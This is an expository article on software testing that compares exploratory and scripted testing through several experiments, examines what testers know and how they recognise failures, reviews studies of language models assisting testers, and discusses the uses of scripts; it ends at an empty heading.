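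Many students complained that 90 minutes was too short. Itkonen and Mäntylä wondered whether the limit had kept them from getting the full benefit of their scripts, so they repeated the experiment without it, on 51 students from a later year. The students worked on their own over a few weeks, with smaller sets of features, and reported their own hours. This time they found slightly more defects with scripts than by exploring (6.06 against 5.47), but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.093). The average student spent 4.58 hours on exploring and 19.47 hours on scripted testing, including 14.12 hours writing the test cases.

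Afzal and colleagues kept the 90-minute limit but applied it to all the work, including writing the test cases. They recruited 46 students and 24 practitioners from three companies. Each person took part in one session, and 35 testers used each approach. The exploratory testers found 8.34 defects on average and the scripted testers 1.83, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

### Which hours count

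Two near-draws and a rout look like a contradiction, but they agree quite well once the hours are the same. The rates below are average defects divided by average hours:

| Experiment | Exploring | Scripts, running time only | Scripts, writing time included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 4.69 per hour | 4.25 | 0.75 |
| Replication | 1.19 | 1.13 | 0.31 |
| Afzal and colleagues | 5.56 | Not separated | 1.22 |

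Excluding the time spent writing scripts, the two approaches found defects at about the same rate. Including it, exploratory testing was about six times as fast in the 2007 experiment, four times as fast in the replication, and between four and five times as fast in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues. Both groups found defects more slowly in the replication, probably because the students had no time limit and kept testing after they had found the easy defects, and because they had fewer features to test.

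The 2007 experiment and the later one by Afzal and colleagues share a set of features, and on that set the scripted group's results changed much more than the exploratory group's. Students who explored found 6.3 defects on average in 2007 and 7.5 in the later experiment. Students with scripts found 5.4 in 2007, when they had written their test cases beforehand, and only 1.4 in the later experiment, when they had to write them during the session.

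This comparison also helps with a weakness in the two Finnish experiments. Every student there wrote test cases before exploring, and although the test cases covered other features, hours of work with jEdit must have taught them something about the program, which may have helped them explore it. The explorers in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues had written no test cases and had received the user's guide only the day before, yet they did at least as well. However, they were different students, and the researchers had picked them from the top 65 per cent of their course.

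Itkonen and Mäntylä give the exploring rate in the replication as 1.49 defects per hour, but 5.47 defects divided by 4.58 hours is only 1.19 per hour. The figures differ because they compared the approaches student by student, so they calculated a rate for each student and averaged the rates. Suppose two explorers find six defects each, one in two hours and the other in ten. Their rates are 3 and 0.6 per hour, which average 1.8, but together they found 12 defects in 12 hours, or one per hour. In the replication, exploring took some students one hour and others as many as 13, and those who took longer found hardly any more defects, so the quick students had very high rates that raised the average.

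The choice of average affects the comparison too. The published rates are 1.49 defects per hour for exploring and 1.32 for running scripts. Dividing total defects by total hours gives 1.19 and 1.13. When the time spent writing scripts is included, the same change reduces exploring's advantage from 4.5 times to 3.8 times. A manager who pays for everyone's hours should use the totals.

She shouldn't expect the same advantage in her own company, though, because the advantage depends on how elaborate the scripts are. The students in 2007 spent seven hours writing test cases for a whole set of features. Those in the replication spent twice as long on half a set. They had weeks to write the test cases and were graded partly on their quality, so they had good reason to polish them. All of these students also ran their scripts only once, which is the least favourable case for scripted testing, because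 scripts take much more effort to write than to rerun.

### How equal is equal

Itkonen and Mäntylä conclude that the approaches don't differ in effectiveness. This is a little too strong, because a small experiment can easily miss a small difference. They calculate that the replication had only a 39 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the size they observed. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2007 experiment from 0.1 defects in favour of scripts to 1.4 in favour of exploring. For the replication, the interval is from 0.1 in favour of exploring to 1.3 in favour of scripts. Either approach could therefore be better by about a fifth under the right conditions.

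The time limit may be one of those conditions. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that a short time limit hurts scripted testing more than exploratory testing, because testers can't finish running the scripts they have written. They point to a 1990 experiment with 179 professional auditors, in which structured procedures helped less as time pressure increased. The difference between the two methods shifted by about 1.3 defects from the original experiment to the replication, which is more than chance would usually produce, even though neither experiment's result is significant by itself. But other changes could also have contributed to the shift. The students in the replication worked unsupervised and had more professional experience, and 48 of the 51 tested with scripts before they explored.

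In the replication, students who spent longer running their scripts tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), but time spent exploring was almost uncorrelated with defects found (0.03). Explorers may run out of ideas early, while testers with scripts stay productive for longer. Or the best explorers may have finished quickly, and the weaker ones may have needed the extra hours to catch up.

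Results varied much more between testers than between the approaches. In the 2007 experiment, the standard deviation was about 2.5 defects with either approach, while the averages differed by only 0.67. The students in the replication together found 40 different defects by exploring and 44 with scripts, although each student found only five or six. A manager who wants to find more defects would do better to add a second tester than to choose between the approaches. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of 25 years of experiments on testing techniques, which similarly concluded that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques.

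### Kinds of defect

An approach that found no more defects could still be worth using if it found different ones. The researchers in all three experiments classified each defect by how many conditions a tester must combine to make it appear. A missing button needs none. The length fault in the invented editor needs two, an edit that leaves the length unchanged and the Save command. They also classified defects by severity and by type. The table gives the share of each group's finds in three classes that matter to the argument:

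| Share of defects found | 2007, exploring | 2007, scripts | Replication, exploring | Replication, scripts | Afzal, exploring | Afzal, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need two or more conditions | 20% | 18% | 46% | 51% | 35% | 21% |
| Severe or critical | 37% | 42% | 40% | 39% | 45% | 26% |
| Interface or usability | 16% | 11% | 18% | 19% | 12% | 31% |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that exploring is better at finding defects that are hard to detect, and potentially at finding critical ones. Their explorers found 30 defects that took three or more conditions to trigger, and their scripted testers found two. But the explorers found more defects in almost every class, and the significance tests compare the number of defects in each class, not each class's share of the total. The scripted shares are also based on very few defects, since the 21 per cent is 13 out of 62.

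Afzal and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for these shares. Their scripted testers had little time left to run tests after writing their test cases, and people in a hurry find the easy defects first. In the other two experiments, scripted testers had at least as much time to run tests as the explorers did, and found hard defects in about the same proportion. In the replication they found slightly more of them. Scripts probably don't keep testers from finding hard defects when there is enough time to run the tests.

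The figures for interface and usability defects are even less consistent. Exploring turned up proportionally more of them in 2007 but far fewer in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, who had expected the opposite. Neither the 2007 experiment nor the replication showed a significant difference in the difficulty, severity or type of the defects found. In 2007, the students found equally many seeded defects with both approaches, and exploring's small lead came entirely from real defects. If the same pattern held elsewhere, experiments with only seeded defects would underrate exploring.

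The paper by Afzal and colleagues also has inconsistent totals for scripted testing. The total is 64 defects in the text but 62 in the tables that classify them. Counted separately for students and practitioners, the same defects add up to only 51, and neither group has any defect that needs three or more conditions, though the overall table has two. These discrepancies don't change the main result, because the explorers' 292 defects are more than four times any of these totals. The share of hard defects barely changes either, at 22 per cent of the 51. But a difference of a few defects in one class is weak evidence.

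### False reports

Programmers waste time on false reports, which are duplicates or reports that the researchers couldn't understand or reproduce. In 2007, students submitted an average of 1.03 false reports each when exploring and 2.08 when using scripts. In the replication, the averages were 1.84 and 2.90. Both differences are significant. In the replication, false reports also made up a larger share of all reports when students used scripts (27.7 per cent) than when they explored (22.6 per cent).

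This is surprising, because a written expected result ought to make a failure easier to judge. Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest that testers with scripts concentrate on one test case at a time and report every mismatch without thinking about what the mismatches have in common. In the invented editor, such a tester might run one case in which "cat" becomes "dog" and another in which "1998" becomes "1999", and report two defects. An explorer who had worked out the cause would report one. A wrong expected result can also produce a false report if the tester trusts it more than the program. The students had written these test cases themselves, and someone running a stranger's script might make more of these mistakes.

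Students in the replication earned points for the number of defects they reported, which may have encouraged them to report doubtful ones. But they had the same incentive with both approaches, so it doesn't easily explain the difference.

Afzal and colleagues give totals of 27 false reports from explorers and 44 from scripted testers, a difference that isn't significant. But the explorers' total doesn't match their figures by group, which are 35 from students and 9 from practitioners and add up to 44. The figures for the scripted groups, 37 and 7, do match their total. The explorers therefore submitted either fewer false reports than the scripted testers or the same number, depending on which count is right. Because the scripted testers found so few real defects, about two in five of their reports were false, against roughly one in ten for the explorers on either count. But the scripted testers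 were short of time, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of the time pressure.

### Bolton's objections and the replies

Michael Bolton advocates exploratory testing, yet his DevelopSense critique of the 2007 experiment is surprisingly harsh. He objects most strongly to how the researchers measured efficiency. They compared defects per 90-minute session, called the approaches equally efficient, and mentioned the seven hours of script writing only on the eighth of ten pages. Bolton asks what the exploratory testers might have found with seven more hours.

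He also thinks the participants were the wrong people. Of the 79 students, 63 had never worked in testing, and he saw no sign that anyone had trained them to explore. Novice jugglers, he writes, would probably drop about as many balls as knives, so watching them would teach us little about juggling. The experiment also had only one round of testing, whereas in practice an explorer returns to the same area several times and uses what she learned on earlier visits. The researchers counted defects but didn't describe which ones each approach missed or how the testers worked. They assumed the explorers had tested ad hoc, though they could have watched or asked them.

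Talks and articles about the experiment by B.J. Rollison of Microsoft had prompted the critique, and he replied in the comments. He agreed that numbers may not give a complete picture and that more research was needed, but said that researchers support their conclusions with facts rather than emotion. Cem Kaner answered that a study can be full of facts and still be about the wrong thing. He wrote that a researcher could measure with perfect rigour how 100 kittens explore without learning anything about professional testers. He added that he hadn't read the paper and was commenting only on the exchange. Another reader objected that computer science students are hardly people off the street, and said that a flawed study had at least given him something to show his managers.

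Later work answers some of these objections. Both later experiments count the time spent on writing. In the replication, the explorers could continue as long as they liked, but they stopped after 4.58 hours on average, having found a little less than they did with scripts. Seven more hours might therefore have produced less than Bolton imagines, at least with students. His point about training is partly mistaken. Itkonen and Mäntylä write that students in both years had the same training, including a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing, though a lecture gives little practice.

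Afzal and colleagues partly answered the objection about novices by including practitioners, who had an average of about four years' experience in testing. The practitioners found an average of 10 defects each by exploring and 2.6 with scripts. They did somewhat better than the students with both approaches, but neither difference was significant. With only 12 practitioners per approach, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of experience, and four years in testing doesn't make someone a skilled explorer. The experiment does show that exploring's advantage in a short session isn't limited to students.

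Nobody has dealt with the other two objections. All three experiments stopped after one round, so they can't show whether explorers improve in a second round, or how much a tester gains from running an old script on a new version. The explorers in all three kept logs, but the researchers didn't use the logs to describe how anyone had tested.

Bolton told the reader with the sceptical managers that he and his colleagues rely on their own experience and their clients', because they haven't found a good study. The students' opinions are a reason to be careful about relying on experience, since people who have just tried both approaches don't seem to be good judges of which one found more defects. In 2007 the students rated scripts as more useful for finding defects, though they had found slightly fewer that way. In the replication they leaned towards exploring, though again they had found slightly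 fewer with the approach they preferred. In both years they believed that scripts had given them better coverage.

### Comparisons on other programs

Two older experiments support the same conclusion, though neither compared quite the same approaches. In the 2002 experiment by Frank Houdek and colleagues, students looked for defects in an executable specification, a description of a system that a computer can run. Ad hoc testing matched systematic techniques with less effort. According to Afzal and colleagues, no single technique revealed most of the defects, and only 44 per cent were found by more than one technique. This supports mixing approaches more strongly than anything in the jEdit experiments.

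Do Nascimento and Machado (2007) compared exploratory testing of mobile phone features with model-based testing, in which testers derive test cases from a formal description of how the program should behave. Exploratory testing took clearly less effort. Itkonen and Mäntylä describe it as equally effective, while Afzal and colleagues write that it produced better results. Both accounts suggest that it did no worse.

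In a more recent experiment in Poland, testers found more defects on average with scripts than by exploring. *Analysis of exploration testing approach and conclusions from implementation in software development* (Kędziora, Kałwak and colleagues, 2020) describes how 30 professional testers from two companies were split evenly among three products. Each tester explored for 15 minutes, took a short break and then ran ready-made test cases for 15 minutes. Testers of a sports streaming application found an average of 2.3 defects by exploring and 4.6 with scripts. The averages were 3.0 and 4.8 for software that checks mobile phones, and 1.6 and 1.8 for a television browser that was nearly finished and had already been through regular automated testing.

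Of these experiments, this one comes closest to running a stranger's script, and it shows that scripts can win when someone else has already written them. But the testers always explored first, so they had spent 15 minutes learning an unfamiliar product before they opened the test cases, and they could report the same defects again. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to explore a product, and only 17 of the 30 testers had explored at work, while 27 had used scripts. The researchers call the results illustrative. Even so, the testers found some defects while exploring that the test cases couldn't reproduce, including, on average, 0.9 of the 2.3 in the streaming application and 1.3 of the 3.0 in the phone software.

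The order of the sessions can also make exploratory testing look better than it is. In *Our Experiment in Exploratory Testing*, Bar describes a trial at his company in which eight testers also explored first. They spent two hours exploring a new browser add-on and reported 23 bugs, then ran conventional scripts and found no new ones. Because Bar counted only new bugs in the second round, the scripts got no credit for finding known ones. He estimated that scripts would have caught three quarters of the 23. He was a little suspicious of the lack of new bugs, because the scripts covered some things that the testers hadn't explored, and he suspected that known bugs were preventing the testers from reaching others.

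*Defect Detection Efficiency A Combined Approach* (2014) is a case study of four industrial projects that compares scripted testing alone with scripted testing plus about 10 per cent exploratory testing. The combined approach found more defects in every project, but some of the gains are hard to believe. In the second project, the total rose from 251 to 851 with 16.2 units of exploratory testing time. If these are person-hours, like the paper's figures for development, the testers would have had to find an additional defect for about every 100 seconds of exploratory work.

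Newer studies mostly address other questions. *Tapir* (2018) compared exploratory testing with and without a tool's guidance, using 54 testers and a program with inserted defects. *A Survey on Web Testing* (2025) includes a comparison of scripted and scriptless testing tools with six participants, only two of whom had done manual testing before. *GUITestScape* (2026) is a collection of 508 preset defects in 61 Android applications, which AI agents explore.

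### Why exploring did as well

Advocates of exploratory testing would credit these findings to what the tester learns from each result. None of the experiments tested this explanation, though it may well be right. Itkonen and Mäntylä couldn't tell whether their explorers used the techniques they had learned or simply clicked around, and write that they would have needed video recordings and testers who thought aloud. Afzal and colleagues suggest instead that explorers may cover more of the program because they skip the design phase, or that following a detailed plan may somehow affect how people think, but their data can't distinguish between these other explanations.

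Another possible explanation is the time spent writing scripts. The scripted testers had to choose their tests in advance and write them out in full, while the explorers did neither. Choosing early may do no harm, and the writing may account for all the lost time. A researcher could check this by asking some testers to plan every test beforehand in a one-line note, then run the tests in order whatever happened. If they did as well as the explorers in the same total time, the advantage of exploring would come mostly from spending less time on writing. If they did much worse, the advantage would come from using the results of one test to choose the next.

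The students' complaints suggest that planning has some value. When exploring, many found it hard to invent tests on the spot, especially systematic combinations of inputs, and some felt lost because they didn't know what to test next. Keeping a log interrupted their work. Three to four times as many students wished they knew jEdit better when exploring as when using scripts, and many thought they should have studied the manual first. When using scripts, they complained that their test cases were too detailed, not detailed enough, or overlapping. Exploring may have done as well as it did despite the lack of preparation, and an hour with the manual might have improved the results.

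The choice of program may also have helped. Everyone in the jEdit experiments had used text editors before, so they didn't need a written expected result to know that a character shouldn't disappear from a file. Afzal and colleagues think this familiarity may be why their students did nearly as well as the professionals. On a payroll system or a medical device, where a wrong answer can look reasonable to an outsider, exploratory testers who don't know the subject might do much worse.

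## What testers know and how they recognise a failure

A tester without written expected results must be her own oracle. She can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. If a payroll program reports that an employee worked 30 hours on Tuesday, it has failed, however long the employee worked. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called this kind of knowledge a partial oracle. But if the program deducts tax at last year's rate, the payslip looks normal, and only someone who knows this year's rate will notice.

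### Twelve recorded sessions

For *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing*, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2012) filmed eight people doing their ordinary exploratory testing at three software companies, to find out what knowledge testers use. They recorded 12 sessions, each lasting from 1 to 2.5 hours. One camera filmed the screen and another filmed the tester, who thought aloud while a researcher sat beside them. The products were for professionals, such as engineers who design buildings or manage electricity networks. Test managers had rated all eight as good testers, but testing was the main job of only three. The others included a software developer and people in customer support.

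The testers recognised 88 failures between them. The researchers sorted these by the kind of knowledge that had mattered most in recognising each one:

| Kind of knowledge | Failures | How testers used it to design tests | How testers used it to judge results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge: the users' work and their field | 20 | Imitating real tasks, or situations that had caused trouble for customers | Asking whether a result would be right and useful in practice, or repeating a calculation in another tool |
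| System knowledge: how this product works and how it has failed before | 41 | Trying to provoke failures that the product had had before, or searching its logs for errors | Comparing a feature with similar ones, or with its own earlier behaviour |
| General knowledge: what any software professional knows | 27 | No examples | Noticing crashes, error messages and garbled layouts |

One tester was testing engineering software that produces control files for the machines that make steel parts. The software was also producing these files for concrete parts. She found this so obviously wrong that she wondered whether the developers knew anything about the field. A tester who knew nothing about construction might have checked that every part had a file and concluded that the software was working correctly.

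Domain knowledge can also help a tester decide what to test. Another tester saved a complex model in the old version of a program and opened it in the new one. The company advised customers to stay with one version throughout a project, but the tester knew that some had to upgrade halfway. Anyone could have recognised the failure that appeared, but someone without that knowledge might never have tried the test.

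Testers often gained system knowledge from earlier failures. When a report showed the date 1 January 1970 instead of an empty field, the tester recognised the problem because she had seen it elsewhere in the product. Testers could also see that a feature had changed for the worse without being able to specify exactly how it should work. When they were unsure, they preferred to ask a developer or another colleague rather than search the documentation.

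The failures that testers recognised through domain knowledge were the easiest to trigger. Four in five needed at most one condition, compared with just under half of the others, although the researchers couldn't classify a quarter of the failures in the general category. Knowing that the result was wrong was harder than triggering the failure. Itkonen and colleagues conclude that companies should have domain experts do exploratory testing even if they have little testing skill. They also consider another explanation, that domain experts find simple failures because they don't know how to provoke complicated ones, but they saw no sign of this when they compared individuals.

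The counts describe these eight testers and aren't estimates for the industry. One researcher did nearly all the sorting, and had to put each failure in a single category even when the tester had drawn on several kinds of knowledge. Many testers said they had found more problems than usual, probably because they worked harder with someone watching and nobody interrupting. The researchers didn't learn what happened to the reports afterwards, so some of the 88 may have been problems that no developer thought worth fixing.

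The researchers suggest that exploratory testing is more efficient than scripted testing because testers can use all this knowledge as they go. The study can't test that idea, because nobody in it worked from a script. Testers who follow a script also have the same knowledge. The jEdit experiments were a poor test of the idea too, because testing a text editor requires little specialist knowledge.

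### Failures outside the area under test

Of the 88 failures, 18 were in parts of the product that the tester wasn't supposed to be testing. Itkonen and colleagues call these windfall failures. Testers came across them while preparing data, using one feature to investigate another, or following a hunch. In the invented text editor, someone testing the save function might open the list of files to check a modification time and notice that the list is in the wrong order.

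Testers recognised 11 of the windfalls through general knowledge, seven through system knowledge and none through domain knowledge. This makes sense, because a person who is busy with something else will mostly notice obvious faults. A manager therefore can't count on windfalls to reveal subtler problems, such as errors in the control files for concrete parts.

The researchers propose that windfalls are a major reason for the efficiency of exploratory testing. They may be right, but scripted testers also prepare data and open other features along the way, and they can notice a crash too. The explorers' advantage probably grows with repetition. Testers following a script repeat the same route, so they will find most of its windfalls on the first run, while explorers take a new route each time. To check this, someone would have to film scripted testers as well and count their windfalls over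 several rounds.

### What testers overlook

A tester may trigger a failure without noticing it. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987), Victor Basili and Richard Selby describe an experiment with 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students. The participants read code, chose test inputs from a specification, or chose inputs that would run every statement in the program. Itkonen and colleagues report that the participants recognised only 70 per cent of the failures they could have observed.

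At that rate, a tester whose tests trigger ten failures reports seven. A written expected result should help, but she still has to compare it carefully with the screen. The number of defects found therefore depends on how well testers notice failures as well as how well they choose tests, and the experiments comparing the two approaches rarely separate these skills.

Knowledge helps testers notice failures. Itkonen and colleagues summarise a 1993 study by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, who asked people to find errors in spreadsheets. Experts in either accounting or the spreadsheet software did better than novices, and people who were experts in both did far better than anyone else. In the field study, testers often needed some system knowledge to recognise even the failures in the domain category. For example, an accountant who has never used the program may not realise that a figure is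 out of date because the program hasn't recalculated it.

Experience in testing has more mixed effects. In a 2011 experiment that Itkonen and colleagues also describe, Pak-Lok Poon and colleagues asked people to identify the aspects of a program that tests should vary. For a file name, these might include its length and whether it contains accented letters. Experienced testers missed fewer aspects and made fewer mistakes overall, but they made more mistakes of certain kinds, and their experience helped less as the function became more complicated. A checklist reduced mistakes of every kind. Poon and colleagues concluded that experience can't replace a systematic method, and recommended teams that mix levels of experience. Their participants were preparing test cases, so the results may not fully apply to exploratory testing, but exploratory testers can easily use a checklist too.

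There is less evidence about training. In a 2010 survey, testers said that experience in testing and domain knowledge both affected their performance, but that training and certification in testing mattered little. Those who learned on the job may be biased towards learning that way. A case study of three projects found that senior testers had typically started with strong domain knowledge and learned testing later, through work, seminars and consultants. This does not show that learning in that order is best.

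### Why a different tester helps

Two testers who each recognise 70 per cent of failures would together recognise 91 per cent if their oversights were independent. But colleagues with the same background tend to overlook the same failures, so a second tester from that background adds much less.

Suppose three people test the text editor, two programmers and a translator:

| Defect in the editor | First programmer | Second programmer | Translator |
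|---|---|---|---|
| Loses edits that leave the length unchanged | Found | Found | |
| Overwrites a file without warning | Found | Found | |
| Displays "Saved" when the disk is full | Found | Found | |
| Erases the clipboard when saving | Found | | |
| Rejects file names with 33 accented letters | | | Found |
| Saves Arabic words in the wrong order | | | Found |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A manager who kept only the two programmers, who have the highest scores, would miss two of the six defects, because the second programmer finds nothing that the first missed. The first programmer and the translator find all six. Even the second programmer and the translator, who have the two lowest scores, find five.

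In *Evaluating the Impact of a Multi-Agent AI Assistant on Human Creativity*, Cai's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, ten people wrote tests for an online shopping cart. Cai then put four faults into the cart and ran their tests. One participant's tests caught three faults. Another participant's tests caught two of the same three, so adding them to the first set would catch no more faults. A third participant's tests caught only one fault, but it was the one the first participant's tests had missed.

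This may help explain why combining testers worked better than combining techniques in the review that Itkonen and Mäntylä cite. A technique such as boundary value analysis helps a tester choose inputs, but she still has to decide which boundaries matter and whether the result looks right. She brings the same knowledge and blind spots to every technique she uses.

Testers using the same technique also find different defects. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from an experiment published in 2012. In it, 48 students had an hour to write unit tests (short programs that check parts of another program) for a Java library with 37 seeded defects. The average student found 3.7 defects and nobody found more than nine, but together the students found 24.

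The ten best students found all 24, so the other 38 added nothing new. A company usually doesn't know in advance who its best testers will be, so it can't save money by hiring only them. It also can't know whose finds will overlap. A reasonable substitute is to choose people with different kinds of knowledge, for example by adding a customer support worker to a team of two programmers.

### Can a language model supply the knowledge?

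A small team can't include an expert in everything, so testers have started asking language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos interviewed 15 testers who used these models at work. Eight used them to create test cases and seven for research and learning. The testers stressed that a person has to check the output, because it can be wrong or inconsistent.

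The text used to train these models covers common software faults thoroughly and most professions to some extent, but it usually includes nothing about the inner workings of a company's own product. A model is therefore likely to supply general knowledge easily, domain knowledge less reliably, and system knowledge only if someone provides it. The studies so far mostly fit this prediction, though none was designed to test it.

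Ramler and colleagues repeated the unit-testing experiment with 30 students who used language models, mostly versions of ChatGPT:

| Average per student | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 27.1 | 59.3 |
| Seeded or real defects found | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| False positives | 2.7 | 5.1 |

A false positive here is a test that fails even though the program is correct. The students with models produced about 0.8 false positives for every defect they found, and the students without models about 0.7, so the quality of the work barely changed. The models mainly helped students do more testing in an hour.

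The two groups of students took part more than a decade apart, and nobody assigned them to use a model or not, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Three students in the newer group also withheld their results, perhaps because they had done badly. Their missing results can't explain the whole difference, since the average would still be 5.9 if all three had found nothing. A bigger concern is that the library closely resembles Java's own, which the models' training text must have covered extensively. One student wrote 31 tests that checked Java's library by mistake. The study is fairly good evidence that models help people test familiar kinds of software, but weak evidence about anything else.

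Cai's participants used a chatbot designed to challenge their assumptions and suggest ideas. One of the four faults in the shopping cart was a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two actions, as when two customers buy the last item at the same time. Five of the seven participants who had the chatbot wrote a test that caught it, and none of the three without it did. If the chatbot made no difference, chance alone would put all five in the chatbot group about one time in 12. On a simple to-do list, participants with the chatbot caught slightly fewer faults than those without it. Six of the ten wrote fewer tests when they had the chatbot, and many complained that it was slow.

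With ten participants and eight faults, this is little more than a pilot study. But the result is plausible. Seven of the ten had never done any exploratory testing, and one participant wrote that the chatbot had brought up things they didn't normally consider, such as simultaneous users. An experienced tester would probably have thought of these unaided, so a similar chatbot might help them much less.

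A model that doesn't know the system it is testing can suggest tests that nobody can run. In *Generating Exploratory Test Suites with ChatGPT*, André and Alves gave GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) screenshots of five applications and asked it for tests. With the simplest prompt, all six of its tests for a flashcard application involved buttons or other elements that didn't exist. The best prompt described the application and asked about one feature at a time, and only 8 of the 203 resulting tests were impossible to run.

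For comparison, professional testers explored each application in two one-hour sessions. The tests from the best prompt revealed 19 faults across the five applications. Across the same applications, the better human sessions found 34 faults and the weaker ones found 18. Three of the applications each had a known fault, graded by difficulty, and GPT-4o's tests revealed only the easy one. Its tests also revealed some faults that both human testers had missed. In a program for writing documentation, for example, leaving a section's title blank duplicated the previous section. By the overlap argument, a model that does no better than the weaker tester can still be worth adding.

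GPT-4o wrote every test in this study before anyone ran one, and one of the researchers then ran them all and judged the results. Despite its title, the study therefore compares scripts written by a model with exploratory testing by people. Two sessions per application is a small sample, and the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the results of all six. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so the totals are a poor guide to what a current model would find.

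### Help with judging results

A model can suggest tests, or it can tell the tester whether a result looks wrong. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Experiment Report*, showed screenshots from video games to 276 people, nearly all of whom played games, and asked them to identify any defects. Each person judged ten images in each of four conditions. They scored 41.3 per cent unaided, 43.8 per cent with notes on possible defects and the game's design, 62.7 per cent with GPT-4o's description and verdict, and 64.4 per cent with both the notes and GPT-4o's output.

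People who saw GPT-4o's answer did worse than unaided people when it had both misdescribed the scene and misjudged the defect, scoring 9.8 against 30.6 per cent on images of that kind. When only the verdict was wrong, they did better than unaided people (51.7 against 37.0 per cent), perhaps because an accurate description helped them to see the defect for themselves. People also failed to use much of the good advice. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o by itself detected defects with 97.1 per cent accuracy, though they may have scored it differently from the participants.

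This is the largest of the studies, but its task was quite unlike real testing. Participants judged 40 images in about six minutes, or nine seconds each, and had no program to experiment with. Each condition also used its own set of 200 images, so some of the difference between conditions may come from some sets being easier. The small effect of the notes doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because reading a few notes is very different from working in a field for years. The experiment best supports the narrower claim that people in a hurry tend to accept a confident wrong answer.

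System knowledge is the kind that a model is least likely to have. In their master's thesis, *An AI Agent for Exploratory Testing Guidance Using Historical Fault Data*, also at Chalmers, Yan and Hu (2026) tried to provide it by building an assistant for testers of radio equipment at the telecommunications company Ericsson. The assistant can search the official documentation and more than 4,000 reports of past problems with the product. Eleven experts compared its answers with those of two other systems, without being told which was which, and cast 175 votes for the most useful answer. The assistant got 72 per cent of the votes. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it runs on, got 14.9 per cent when it answered without the reports, and Ericsson's general AI assistant got 13.1 per cent.

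The same model did much worse alone, so most of the advantage must come from what Yan and Hu added, which included instructions and search tools as well as the reports. The advantage was largest for questions about diagnosing a fault, where the assistant got 89 per cent of the votes. It was smallest, at 58 per cent, for advice on planning tests and configuring equipment, which is closest to what an explorer needs when choosing her next test.

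The experts voted on which answer they preferred, but nobody measured whether testers with the assistant find more defects. The comparison may not have been truly blind, because only the assistant could cite Ericsson's own trouble reports by number, and experts who noticed the numbers could have guessed which answer was the assistant's.

The assistant also made mistakes even with access to the records. Someone asked it how to set up BGP, a method of routing traffic between networks, on a device that doesn't support it. The assistant gave the commands and cited the official documentation. An engineer who knew the device would have spotted the error immediately, but a new tester, who has the most to gain from such an assistant, would probably have typed in the commands.

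## What scripts are good for

The experiments judged scripts by the defects testers found with them in a single round. Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge that this may be unfair. Companies also write test cases to track coverage, divide work among testers, fulfil contracts and show who is accountable, which students testing a text editor once don't need to do. Itkonen and Mäntylä expect these benefits to grow with the size of the company, the number of regression rounds and the need for formal certification.

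Suppose a company sells payroll software, changes it every month and has to prove to regulators that it works. The case for scripts is strongest for a company like this. After each change it must find out whether the old functions still work, and a script lets it repeat exactly the same test. It must also know which requirements nobody has tested, so it can label each script with the number of the requirement it covers. If it has only two payroll experts, they can write scripts for twenty less skilled testers to run. If 198 of 200 scripts pass in March and only 171 pass in April, the program has probably got worse, because the tests haven't changed. When an auditor asks what the company tested, a manager can hand over the scripts with their results. For these benefits, the company may reasonably accept finding some defects more slowly than it would by exploratory testing.

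### Coverage and repetition

Companies that use exploratory testing report several of these problems. In their 2005 case study, Itkonen and Kristian Rautiainen interviewed seven practitioners at three such companies. According to Itkonen's dissertation, coverage was the biggest problem. Testers couldn't test everything, so they had to guess where the product was weak and compete for domain experts' time. They kept few records, which made it hard to say afterwards what they had tested. One company also had trouble reproducing failures, because its product offered many ways to do each task and a single task could take a hundred steps or more.

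But all three companies also said they used exploratory testing because their products had too many combinations of features to cover with detailed test cases. Scripts would have made their coverage easier to measure but would not necessarily have increased it.

Every focus group that Ghazi and colleagues held at four Swedish companies also named the difficulty of tracing coverage as a major drawback of freer testing, and one participant missed the feeling of having ticked off 100 test cases. That feeling can be misleading. With the four scripts for the invented text editor, a manager could tick off the requirement that the program saves changes, even though the program loses "bats". The students in the jEdit experiments rated their coverage higher with scripts. Yet when they described problems in their own words, about the same share, 10 to 20 per cent, complained of poor coverage with each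 approach.

Writing a script can help even if nobody runs it. In *Towards a hybrid testing process unifying exploratory testing and scripted testing* (Shah, Gencel and colleagues, 2014), five practitioners with at least ten years' experience discussed the strengths and weaknesses of both approaches. One pointed out that people find mistakes in the requirements while designing test cases from them, before there is anything to test. Questions like the MapMaker tester's about the zoom levels would then come up earlier, when acting on the answers takes less work.

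Programmers need to repeat a failure exactly to find the fault, and testers need to repeat a test exactly on the next version. Explorers can make failures repeatable by taking good notes or recording the screen, although one focus group participant warned that testers who concentrate on reproducing failures stop exploring. Capture-and-replay tools can partly meet the need to repeat tests. Di Martino (2023) describes tools that record a tester's actions in an Android application and turn them into a script that can run again on other devices. An explorer can therefore decide after a session which tests to repeat.

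Scripts are clearly better for comparing versions of a program. If exploratory testers report 30 bugs in March and 12 in April, the program may have improved, or the testers may have looked in less fruitful places. If they followed the same scripts both months, a manager can rule out the second explanation. However, repeating every test is wasteful. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite an analysis of manual regression testing on a complex product line, which suggests that testers run redundant tests unless someone manages the work carefully.

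### Skill and proof

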